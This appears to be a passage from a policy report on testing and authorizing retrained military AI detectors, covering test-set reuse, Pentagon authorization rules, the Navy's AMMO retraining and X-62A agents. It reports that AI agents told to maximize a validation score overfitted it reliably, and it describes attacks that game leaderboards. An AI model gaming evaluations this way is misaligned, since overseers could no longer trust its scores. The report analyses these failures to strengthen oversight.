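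Two measures from this research show the problem in the invented example. The first is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 1,840 out of 1,900, or 97 percent. The second is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, which is only 40 percent, so 60 of the new detector's 100 mistakes are ones its crews have never seen.

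Some flips come from randomness in training, not from the new data. A tester could measure this background rate by having the developer train two models with the old recipe and counting the flips between them, then check whether the decoy update causes more. The method in *Positive-Congruent Training* reduces flips by giving extra weight during training to examples that the old version got right. This protects only the kinds of examples in the training data.

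An update can make a model less resistant to tampering as well as less accurate. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes ordinary negative flips from robustness negative flips, in which the old version withstood a deliberate alteration of the input and the new one doesn't. For a military detector, the alteration could be a painted pattern that makes a launcher look like a bus. A regression suite of only unaltered images would miss this loss, so testers have to include altered copies and rerun the attacks against each new version.

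A program can guard against hidden losses by setting a release limit for each class, such as blocking any version that loses more than two points of recall on ambulances. With only 100 ambulance images, however, a two-point loss is two images, which background flips could easily explain. By the same calculation as before, testers need about 2,350 ambulance images to detect a one-point fall, but only about 210 to detect a five-point fall if the versions differ on 7 percent of them.

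Limits on many classes also produce false alarms. If a programme runs independent checks on 20 classes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it will block a harmless update 64 percent of the time. Testers can cut the chance to 0.25 percent per class, but then they need almost twice as many images of each. With a limited supply of images, the more classes a programme tries to protect, the less well it can protect each one.

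### How a test set wears out

These calculations assume that the test images had no influence on the model. That is true of the first update, but by the tenth, the developer knows how the nine earlier versions performed and has kept the changes that seemed to help, some of which only happened to suit those particular images. This problem, called adaptive overfitting, can occur even if the developer never sees an image, because each reported result reveals a little about the test set.

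A developer with access to the test data can inflate a model's score without intending to. Suppose the developer trains ten equally accurate versions and submits the one with the best test score. On 2,000 images, a score near 95 percent has a standard error of about half a point, so the submitted version's score will overstate its accuracy by roughly 0.75 points on average, or by less if the versions tend to make the same mistakes.

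A determined developer can do far better. On a test with 2,000 images, half of them showing a vehicle, the developer could submit 500 models that answer "vehicle" or "no vehicle" at random. About half of them will score slightly above 50 percent by luck. If the developer reverses the answers of the others and has all 500 vote on each image, the vote will score about 65 percent on the test set and 50 percent on any other images.

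*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models to a public ranking. Its method publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A developer who submitted the 500 random models would then learn almost nothing from their small differences in luck. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that an attack that builds on each improvement in turn could still cause severe overfitting on a small test set, because even the best score so far reveals too much about the test data. Hidden test sets of new enemy equipment are likely to be small too. The 2016 paper proposes publishing an estimate based on random resampling of the test data instead of the rounded score.

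A military release test needs a pass-or-fail decision more than a ranking. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that makes such decisions. It works like the automatic checks that software companies run on every change to their code. The user sets a condition, such as requiring the new version to be at least two points more accurate than the old one, and states how much error they can tolerate and how many updates they expect. The system calculates how many labelled examples this requires, passes or fails each version, and alerts the user when the test set is used up. The developer can then use the old set as validation data.

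For a simple condition on accuracy, the number of examples comes from a standard inequality that makes no assumption about the shape of the errors:

*n* = ln(*H*/δ)/(2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and *H* is the number of cases the guarantee must cover. For one version, with a tolerated error of one percentage point and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, *n* is about 46,000. If the program tests 32 versions and keeps the results from the developer, *H* is 32 and *n* rises to about 63,000. If the developer learns each result, the next version can depend on the whole record of passes and fails. There are 2³² possible records, more than four billion, and *n* rises to about 157,000. This is only 3.4 times the single-version requirement because *n* grows with the logarithm of *H*. These totals are much larger than the 8,150 worked out earlier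 mainly because the guarantee is much stricter.

Testers can reduce the number of labeled examples they need. With a tolerance of five points instead of one, about 6,300 examples are enough for 32 updates. Testers can also replace the test set as soon as one version passes. Until then the record contains only fails, so the developer has learned very little and the smaller figure of 63,000 applies. Comparing versions directly reduces the number most, because testers only have to label the images on which two versions disagree, and they can find those images without labels. If at most 10 percent of the answers change, Renggli and colleagues calculate that about 2,200 new labels per update are enough for one-point precision.

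They tried the system on eight successive models that a team had entered in a contest to recognize emotions in text messages, using 5,509 test examples. Under each of three release conditions, the system kept the seventh model rather than the eighth. The test scores supported this choice, though the team would presumably have preferred its latest model.

The system does not solve the ambulance problem because its conditions, as published, could refer only to the accuracy of the old and new versions and the share of answers that differ between them. The invented detector changes around 6 percent of its answers and keeps its accuracy at 95 percent. It could therefore be released under a rule that allowed up to 10 percent of answers to change but no drop in accuracy.

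Two papers extend the same reasoning to AI agents that revise themselves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents a method that reveals only whether each revision was accepted, and spreads a fixed allowance for error over every possible sequence of decisions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is stricter, because its guarantee holds only if the developer freezes each candidate before anyone collects a fresh sample to judge it. For the drone detector, every update would then need new flights and new labels, which would use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

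### How much reuse matters in practice

The theory describes the worst case, and ordinary development seems to be much more benign. Researchers usually check this by collecting a new test set for a benchmark that has been used for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images. But the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and each point gained on the old set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If years of reuse had made progress on the old set illusory, the later gains should have shrunk on the new images.

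Differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that models designed before ImageNet existed show a comparable drop, though nobody could have tuned them to it. It also describes a follow-up study of about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. The fresh data in those contests came from exactly the same source as the original test data, and the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

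This helps when choosing the better of two detectors, but it helps less when enforcing a release limit, which depends on the actual score. A detector that scores 95 percent on the stored images and 83 percent on new ones may keep its place in the ranking and still fall well short of a 90 percent limit.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the damage more directly by training 36,000 models and choosing the training settings with either separate validation data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but usually by less than the variation between repeated training runs. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches led to equal test scores in 48 percent of tuning runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. On a text task with only about 4,000 examples, the scores were equal in 13 percent of tuning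 runs, and the inflation was larger relative to the variation between training runs. Each tuning run compared 30 settings, so the experiment is closer to one careful retraining than to a year of weekly updates tested on the same hidden images.

AI agents can now do the retraining too, and their behaviour depends heavily on what data they can access. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents develop models for eight tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten their best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the agents overfitted reliably. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on data the agents had never touched. In the main experiments, the software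 kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace, so the safeguard didn't rely on the agents following an instruction. A programme that automates its retraining would have to keep the independent test set out of its agents' workspace in the same way.

They also calculated how much the guaranteed margin of error around the score grows as the validation data is reused. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, it widens from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

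The most worrying result for military testers is that the class-by-class scores that would expose the ambulance problem can also require a much larger test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied feedback on several criteria instead of one overall score. Each criterion, and each way of weighting them, gives a new version another chance to rank first, which reveals something about the hidden data to the developer. In the worst case, the test set has to grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is proportional to that logarithm, the size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, which is much faster. For 1,000 submissions, the natural logarithm is only about 7, so a moderately long list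 of vehicle types might be enough to cause this faster growth.

They also attacked four sets of language-model tests, using thousands of submissions that chose at random between two existing models. The attacker falsely reached first place in 95 percent of trials on average when it received feedback on separate tasks, compared with 49 percent when it received feedback only for a new overall record. They leave open how often normal development runs into this weakness. Their result is compatible with an earlier paper, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), which found that having more classes makes overfitting harder. The danger comes from telling the developer how the model did on each class, and a detector with twenty classes can still be given a single overall score.

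One compromise is to show the class-by-class results to the official who signs and give the developer only a pass or a fail. But if a version fails, the developer can't tell whether the problem is ambulances or snow, and may try changes at random. Testing those changes also uses up the test set. The testers could release some of the ambulance images to the developer and replace them with new ones, as ease.ml/ci does with a whole test set. This would be most difficult for the classes whose images are hardest to find.

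### Labels, classes and limits

Every formula above requires a correct label for each image, and someone has to label the images of new enemy equipment. Suppose six of the 60 pictures labelled as the new decoy actually show real launchers. A perfect detector would score 90 percent on them, and one that had learned the labeller's mistakes could score 100. Renggli and colleagues assume two seconds per example when they estimate the practical labelling effort. An intelligence analyst who has to find a strike report or a radar track before naming an object may need an hour. Labelling only the images on which two versions disagree saves time, but if both versions mistake the new decoy for a launcher, nobody looks at the picture.

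Someone also has to decide what counts as a class. If the labels don't separate ambulances from other vans, the 40 lost ambulances are counted in a much larger group, where the loss is hard to notice. Covered trucks aren't a type of vehicle, so testers can group them only if someone recorded which trucks had tarpaulins. Ten vehicle types, four kinds of cover, three seasons and two sensors make 240 combinations, and 300 images of each would make 72,000 images, so people who know the enemy and the terrain have to choose the combinations that matter.

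The share of test images that show a vehicle is also a choice. The old detector in the decoy case had a precision of 90 percent on a set in which one image in five showed a vehicle. It wrongly flagged 38 of the 1,600 images without a vehicle, or 2.4 percent. Over countryside where one image in a thousand shows a vehicle, the same detector would have a precision of about 3.5 percent, and its operator would have to dismiss nearly every alert. A program can calculate either figure, but someone has to specify which countryside the drones will fly over.

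According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers are generally unlikely to be able to work out for themselves how much error a mission can tolerate. In its example, the contract for a chemical-agent detector rewards catching every attack, so training pushes the model towards so many false alarms that soldiers may be unable to use it. The error limit also determines how much test data is needed. An official who accepts at most one ambulance in 1,000 being mistaken for a target needs a test on about 3,000 ambulance pictures with no such mistake, and must either find the pictures or settle for a weaker claim.

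The official must also decide whether a version passes or fails when the data can't settle the matter, and ease.ml/ci has a setting for this. Failing doubtful versions blocks some good updates, while passing them lets through some bad ones. For conditions meant to catch unacceptably poor models, most of the tool's early users, which were universities and technology companies, wanted doubtful versions to pass. An officer responsible for drones over a town with ambulances might well choose to fail them, and would then have to explain to the crews why they were still flying with a detector that attacks inflatable launchers.

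## Automated evidence in military software authorization

The Pentagon has accepted more automation in deciding what software may run on its networks than in most other parts of the approval chain. That permission covers only cybersecurity, but a Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 takes much the same approach to software testing in general, including tests of detectors.

### Who lets software onto the network

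A Department of Defense (2014) instruction required every information system to have an authorizing official. According to U.S. Army (2025) guidance, nobody else in the organisation can accept the security risk of running the system.

The official follows the Department of Defense's Risk Management Framework, whose current rules are in *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). For the drone in the decoy example, a team estimates how much harm a breach could do, chooses security controls such as encryption and access limits, and builds them in. Assessors check the controls and report weaknesses. The authorizing official then weighs the remaining risk and signs or refuses an authorization to operate (ATO). After that, the team monitors the controls and reports changes.

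In practice, most of the effort went into getting the authorization signed. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo to senior leaders, conceded that the department was falling short on monitoring afterwards. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Revamps Tech Strategies to Advance DevSecOps*, George Lamb, a Pentagon software official, described the old process, in which a team handed over a finished product and security staff then examined it "without context". This process works poorly for a detector that changes every week, because either each update waits for the assessors or their report describes a model that is no longer in use.

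### Permission without an expiry date

In April 2018, the Air Force approved the first continuous authorization, for its software unit Kessel Run, according to the *cATO Playbook*, a guide from the software company Rise8. Kessel Run could still produce a complete authorization package for every release in real time.

The 2022 Department of Defense memo set department-wide conditions for continuous authorization to operate. The authorizing official must show that security data reach a dashboard in near real time and that defenders can respond to an attack just as quickly. Scanning for weaknesses and patching them is not enough. The developers must also use an approved pipeline, the chain of programs that builds, checks and delivers each version. The official takes the case to the service's chief information security officer, and together they present it to the department's chief information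 security officer, who decides. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), the Army's chief information officer grants the authorization.

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* sets more detailed conditions. An applicant needs an existing ATO with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". Qualified outsiders must try to break into the system within 90 days, and then every year. The team must keep an inventory of its software components and demonstrate each control gate, an automated check that blocks a release when a result crosses a set threshold.

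With this in place, the decoy update could go out in an afternoon. An engineer submits the new weights, and the pipeline packages them with the rest of the software, scans the package for known vulnerabilities and lists its components. If no check fails, the update is sent to the drones.

The drone may have its own ATO, separate from the one that covers the developers' pipeline. The Department of Defense criteria allow for this, giving the example of a Navy software team whose products run on ships that each have their own ATO. The team and the ship need an agreement under which software goes to the ship and results come back. The drone's authorizing official would therefore have a say in such an agreement, but perhaps not in each version of the detector.

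A continuous authorization has no expiry date. The security chief can revoke it after an incident, a bad assessment or a change in how much risk the department will tolerate, and the system then normally falls back on its original authorization to operate (ATO). New versions keep going out until an official intervenes, whereas under a one-time authorization new software stays off the network until an official signs. A leadership with a reluctant authorizing official would therefore prefer continuous authorization, although it would still need the outside testers to come every year.

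### The risk construct of 2025

On 24 September 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It criticised the old framework for relying on "static checklists and manual processes". The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles, including continuous monitoring to achieve a "constant ATO posture".

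MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the construct replaces the Risk Management Framework, which officials had vowed for months to "blow up", but the working documents have changed less than that suggests. The Department of War's software policy library still lists the memo and criteria for continuous authorization. The department's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for software teams that use AI, still directs them to get their tools authorized under the old framework's instruction. The detector's developers probably still need the same official to accept the same kind of risk, with more automated monitoring afterwards.

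The Department of Defense's Cyber Security Risk Management Construct adds little guidance on testing whether software does its job well. Its test phase includes "comprehensive validation and stress testing" before a system reaches full operating capability, but the announcement of the construct doesn't explain how much of that testing to repeat for later updates. The department's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* explains the principle of "cyber survivability" in terms of encryption, multi-factor authentication, monitoring and incident planning, rather than performance in battle.

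### Testing without a final gate

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), formally Instruction 8430.01, covers more than cybersecurity and applies to nearly all the department's software, including software embedded in weapons. Research and prototype software is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

Under the instruction, testing, security scans and deployment are "continuous activities, not final gates". The services must automate this work as far as practical so that developers, users and testers get feedback "with every code change". Retraining can change a model's weights without changing any code, so a pipeline that follows this wording literally could skip its tests when a detector gets entirely new weights. The instruction doesn't require engineers to treat a new weights file as a change, though they can easily set the pipeline to do so.

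It also directs the services to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level" and to keep verifying "operational capability" through automated evidence. For the decoy update, the lowest practical level might be the team that trained the detector. That team would then be judging its own work, and it wants the update to go out. Directive 3000.09 still requires a changed weapon to be retested. The Department of War instruction also calls for formal evidence to support "risk-based fielding decisions", so someone has to make those decisions, but it doesn't specify who.

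The instruction also requires the operational test office to have operational testers plan early, observe development and accept "validated automated test artifacts", such as regression test results, as "test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity". The last phrase could be a condition the artifacts must meet, which would let a tester reject scores from stored images that look nothing like the battlefield. It could also mean that validated artifacts automatically meet that condition, so the tester must accept the scores. The first reading fits better with the rest of the instruction, which still calls for evaluation in "realistic mission environments", but it leaves open who validates the artifacts. If the developer does, an evaluator who accepts them is relying on the developer's opinion of its own tests.

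The instruction lets developmental and operational testers use data from the same event but requires each group to evaluate it separately. For example, a single flight over decoys could let developmental testers measure the model's recall and operational testers see whether crews trust its alerts. This requires government testers to be present while the software is still changing. The Department of Defense's *Software DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) guides them on testing inside rapid release pipelines.

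For cybersecurity, the Department of War instruction treats automated results as only "a portion" of the evidence and requires periodic tests by independent government teams, who check the findings and look for ways to attack the system. The instruction doesn't require independent teams to check periodically whether a detector still recognizes covered trucks. Other rules partly cover this, including the manual that requires test data to be kept from the developer. The instruction's list of references omits both that manual and Directive 3000.09. The omission doesn't cancel either of them, but a programme office that worked only from the list might never learn that it needs a hidden dataset.

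### Are new weights an AI-generated change?

Under the Department of War instruction, a human must review and approve any "AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". If retraining produces such a change, an automated pipeline can't release a new detector by itself. The instruction doesn't define "AI-generated changes", and its glossary has no entry for retraining or model weights.

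A programme office could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The rule appears in a part of the instruction about AI in software development, and most of the surrounding text concerns code written by an AI tool. Engineers wrote the training program that produces the weights, and it follows a fixed procedure for reducing errors. On this view, the detector is the product, and no AI helped develop it.

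The opposing argument rests on the rule's use of the word "changes" instead of "code", which appears in the sentences before and after it. A learning algorithm has altered what the drone reports to its operator, and no engineer chose the new behaviour line by line. The rule is presumably meant to ensure that a person looks at changes no person wrote, and new weights are a clear example.

The case for human approval gets stronger as more of the pipeline is automated. If an engineer picks the decoy images, starts the training and chooses among the results, a person has made the main decisions. If an AI agent does all three, as agents did for part of the work in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the new version looks much more like an AI-generated change. Many programmes will probably fall in between, with software proposing labels and people correcting some of them.

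Even then, the rule covers only security- or safety-critical functions, which the instruction also doesn't define. Overlooking trucks under tarpaulins may not count as a failure of such a function, just as it may not count under the directive's rule on safety features.

A reviewer can't find a mistake in a retrained model by reading its hundred million weights, as they could by reading a hundred lines of AI-written code. The reviewer must approve the update based on test results, so the human check is only as good as the tests. Under the instruction, tests written by an AI tool also count as code and must get the same review as hand-written code.

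The Department of War guide for software teams is stricter about automation in some ways. It defines six levels of autonomy for AI agents. At the highest, an agent releases software by itself, which the guide doesn't recommend for most environments. The guide doesn't cover model training, so it would help a team whose AI agent rewrites the drone's camera software but not one whose pipeline retrains the detector.

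The guide warns that when tired reviewers can't keep up with the volume, their approval is "compliance theater, not assurance". This applies to retrained detectors too. If an office receives 20 a week and carefully reviewing the results for each takes a day, it needs four full-time reviewers. With only one, most of the approvals will be guesses.

The two documents also differ on who is accountable for a mistake. The Department of War instruction holds developers and their teams "fully accountable" for code that AI generates or modifies, while the guide holds the person who reviews and approves the work accountable. After a mistaken strike on a bus, a developer and a reviewer could each cite one of the documents to argue that the other is accountable.

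### Benchmarks before and after release

The Department of War instruction also requires the services to define measurable performance benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability" and verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory. They must then monitor the benchmarks for as long as the capability is in use. These duties apply whether or not new weights count as an AI-generated change, and they are the closest the instruction comes to requiring a regression test for a retrained detector.

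How often the Army must verify its benchmarks depends on what "capability" means. If it means vehicle detection in general, the Army could verify them once, before the first drone flew, but if each release counts as a deployment, the Army has to verify them every time. The second reading makes more sense in an instruction about continuous delivery, and a cautious programme would follow it.

The Army also chooses the benchmark. It could set a minimum recall for covered trucks, measured on images the developer has never seen. It could instead set a minimum overall accuracy on the developer's own test images, which the invented detector that lost 40 ambulances would meet. The instruction has no pass mark and doesn't require anyone to compare the new version with the old one. It refers to other AI policies and industry standards for benchmarks.

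Monitoring a detector in service is difficult because crews see only what it flags. Their record of dismissed false alerts gives a fair estimate of precision, but missed vehicles leave no record. If the old detector from the decoy case were used where one image in a thousand shows a vehicle, it would miss 14.5 percent of those vehicles, and about one in 6,700 unflagged images would contain one. Someone would have to look through roughly 135,000 unflagged images to find 20 missed vehicles. A program can easily count alerts, but a drop in alerts could mean that the detector has become worse or that the enemy has moved its vehicles.

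The instruction doesn't require any particular response when a benchmark score falls, such as retraining the model, returning to the older version or calling the authorizing official. It does require software that uses AI to notify "appropriate stakeholders" of any bias it detects. A detector that fails on one kind of vehicle could perhaps count as biased in the statistical sense, but crews could rely on this requirement for better alerts only if it were interpreted generously.

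Two other passages might help. One requires the under secretary for research and engineering to work with the operational test office on methods to "validate models against operational data", including safety-critical behaviour. That would be very useful if "models" includes detectors, but the word may refer to engineering simulations. The other requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". A detector on a drone does neither, so a narrow reading could exclude it, but the record's stated purpose is to trace "AI-driven components", which favours including the detector.

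### An invented targeting programme

The instruction makes the software acquisition pathway the preferred route for buying all the department's software. The pathway, a set of purchasing rules from 2020, has a planning phase followed by repeated cycles of development and release. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway's rules give a programme office enough direction to buy a targeting model.

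They took two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase on paper. "Targeting AI" combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and has to run near the front line with poor communications. The second is a conventional flight planner that works out fuel-efficient routes from weather and aircraft data. Any gap that appeared only for Targeting AI would be due to the AI and not to vague purchasing rules in general. They rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent for five parts of the planning.

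| Part of the planning | Rating for Targeting AI | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Where training data came from, how good the labels are, which dataset version is which |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided the office also finds separate guidance on testing AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Which data and weights went into each release |
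| Monitoring and updates | Partial | How much decline should lead to retraining or a new authorization |
| Human oversight | Partial | When someone must check that operators can override the system |

Lugo and Davis found none of the five entirely absent, and the rules were generally good enough for the flight planner. For the targeting model, they found weak or missing guidance on the details that matter most after retraining. For instance, an office can learn from the rules that it should monitor its model, but not how large a drop in performance requires it to act. They warn that a team may then treat a major change to the model as an ordinary software update and skip the performance checks it needs.

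When traceability is poor, investigators may be unable to tell whether a drone attacked the wrong vehicle because someone tampered with the training data, replaced the weights or exploited a flaw in the code. A team may also struggle to restore an older version if nobody recorded which data, weights and settings belonged to it.

Testing got the best rating partly because the assessment included supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. The core purchasing rules are less specific about models whose behaviour varies with conditions, so an office that overlooks that guidance could write a test plan suited to conventional software, such as a flight planner. Similarly, much of the direction on monitoring came from a government-wide memorandum on buying AI, which recommends test data that the agency controls and performance standards for each new version.

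The ratings are one person's judgement, because the only one of the two researchers who had worked in defence purchasing did all the coding. The researchers looked only at planning documents, so a real programme with experienced staff might do much better than the guidance requires. Their collection of documents dates from November 2025, before Instruction 8430.01 took effect. The instruction narrows some of the gaps by requiring benchmarks before deployment and some record of models and data, but it sets no trigger for retraining and doesn't clearly require a record that links each set of weights to its training images.

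Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI, in which every programme would have to write down its triggers for retraining, rollback and new authorization. Each programme would at least have to decide, before an enemy deploys inflatable decoys, how many missed trucks are too many, though it could still choose a bad number.

### A secure detector that misses trucks

All the security evidence for the decoy update can be sound even if the detector performs poorly. A digital signature, for example, shows that the file on the drone is the one the pipeline produced. If training mistakenly taught the detector to ignore loose fabric, the signature confirms only that the flawed detector reached the drone unchanged.

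A control gate can block a release for low recall on covered trucks as easily as for a known vulnerability. But the Department of Defense criteria for continuous authorization all concern cybersecurity, so a team could satisfy them without any gate for accuracy.

The gap could widen as the services share more software. The Department of War instruction requires authorizing officials to accept standard security evidence from other parts of the department, to avoid repeating assessments. This is sensible for security, because a flaw in the code remains wherever the drone flies, but a detector's recall can change with the terrain. A unit in Norway could receive a detector trained on desert imagery, with the required security evidence but no evidence of how it performs over snow.

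## Retraining in days: the Navy's mine-hunting drones and the X-62A aircraft

The US Navy sends drones along the seabed to look for mines with sonar. A model trained to find mines on sand may do badly on rock or among debris, much as a detector trained in the desert may do badly in snow. The Navy used to need about six months to get an updated model onto its drones, but a project called Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations (AMMO) has cut that to days.

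The Navy started AMMO in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Five software companies supplied the tools for updating models, while Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the models, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. The models mark possible mines for sailors to look at, so they advise people, as the scout drone's detector does.

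### From the seabed back to the drone

The first step is to get the sonar recordings off the drone. Software then turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry for one of the tools, developers can find new targets faster by grouping images by their embeddings. A group unlike anything in the training data may show a new type of mine or only an unfamiliar type of rock.

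Someone has to decide whether each object is a mine and label the images. Public descriptions of AMMO contain little information about who does this. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that sailors review the images, and their judgments would be an obvious source of labels. The software can speed up the work by presenting fifty similar shapes together, but a sailor who mistakes one fish trap for a mine may mislabel all fifty.

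Developers retrain the model on the enlarged dataset. A tool from Weights & Biases records versions of the data and models, which should let a team restore an older version or trace a mistake to the images that caused it. Lugo and Davis found that Pentagon purchasing guidance was weak on this kind of record-keeping.

Evaluation comes next, but compression complicates it in a way the decoy example didn't cover. A drone's processor is small, so another tool compresses the retrained model, partly by storing its weights less precisely, and translates it for that processor. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* entry reports "minimal accuracy loss" but gives no figure. Compression changes the weights again, so the model can get borderline images wrong that it previously got right, just as it can after retraining. A regression test on the full-sized model would miss these new errors, so testers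 need to run it on the compressed one. The catalogue entries list validation as a step but don't specify which of the two models it covers.

The Navy can now send the new version to a drone when it surfaces, instead of taking the drone out of the water. Monitoring then starts again. The tool in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* entry checks for data drift, meaning that the new images as a whole differ from the training images. This is useful when a drone moves from Hawaii to the Red Sea, but less useful against a single new mine, because six odd images among 10,000 of familiar sand hardly change the overall pattern. A drift alert also shows only that the model's inputs have changed, not whether its answers are wrong.

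### Speed without an accuracy figure

AMMO's best-known result comes from a naval exercise in the fall of 2023, where the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models and sent them back to the operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that update time fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days. A 97 percent reduction from six months would leave about six days.

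It is less clear what the six days include. *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, a case study by Domino Data Lab, which integrates the tools, reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days and retraining time from 12 months to six days. If one follows the other, a full update takes 12 days.

The figures also don't show that testing got faster. Before AMMO, software updates had to wait for hardware maintenance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026). The Navy could have saved months by ending that wait and still kept every old check, or it could have dropped half the checks. Outsiders can't tell whether it cut any testing without a breakdown of the original six months.

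None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure for the retrained models. In the case study, a Navy commodore describes staying "confident in their performance", but there is no recall, precision or false-alarm rate from before or after retraining. Officials told Bloomberg that the models had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter with ten fewer sailors. Those savings are real, but a detector that missed a third of the mines could also produce them.

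The government ran formal acceptance tests on at least one of the tools. Fiddler AI lists three phases, covering the software's functions, its security and its automated deployment. A tool can pass all three even if the models that go through it are poor. None of the companies names the person who approves a new model or mentions a version that failed.

The public accounts describe only one human check, the sailors' review of images before the Navy declares a shipping zone clear. This review works well against false alarms, since a sailor can recognise a fish trap. But the models have mostly replaced the work of going through all the footage, so sailors probably look mainly at flagged images and, like the drone crews, don't see what the model missed. The Navy could measure how often mines are missed by laying dummies in known positions and counting how many the drones find, but someone has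 to know what a new enemy mine looks like to make a dummy of it.

The project has since moved into production with a Navy information warfare centre, according to Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*. Domino won a $16.5 million award in April 2025. A year later, with Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*). Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year".

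A week may be long enough to retrain a model on whatever pictures of Iranian mines exist but too short to find out how well it works, because a model can score perfectly on a handful of pictures and still have a high failure rate. The Navy's incentives also favour speed. Its AI strategy of July 2026 introduced a metric called Mean Time to Effect, which Domino describes as the time from raw sensor data to an effect in operations. Unless someone also measured errors, a programme could look better by skipping a slow accuracy test.

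### Changing the agent between flights

In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, engineers could replace a model within hours. The models, usually called agents, flew a fighter jet in mock dogfights but did not identify targets. The opponents were simulated in the first flights, in December 2022, and the opponent in the September 2023 dogfights was a piloted F-16 taking part in the test. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot, notes that this work did not involve real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. The programme is therefore good evidence about how to update a model quickly without crashing the aircraft, but it does not show whether an updated model can tell a launcher from a decoy.

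The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's operational test manual does not cover.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an official Air Force release, confirms the widely repeated figure of over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. This is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because a neural network's weights aren't lines of code. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives a better measure from a related programme on the same aircraft, in which a team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. Engineers could load agents from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes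 after takeoff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

Most of the checking took place in simulation. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, describes three stages: tests in a simulator, tests with the agent running on real aircraft hardware, and supervised flight. Before live flight, an agent was expected to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 percent of those in which it was defending. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed.

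Simulation suits this kind of model well. The simulator tracks both aircraft, so it can score a fight without a labeller. Shield AI ran millions of simulated fights a day. AMMO's developers have no such supply of test cases, because each sonar image of a real mine has to be collected at sea.

But high win rates in simulation did not reveal every problem. Agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe, so engineers had to add structural limits before anyone flew with them. In early flights, pilots noticed that an agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the opponent, and engineers built that into the training.

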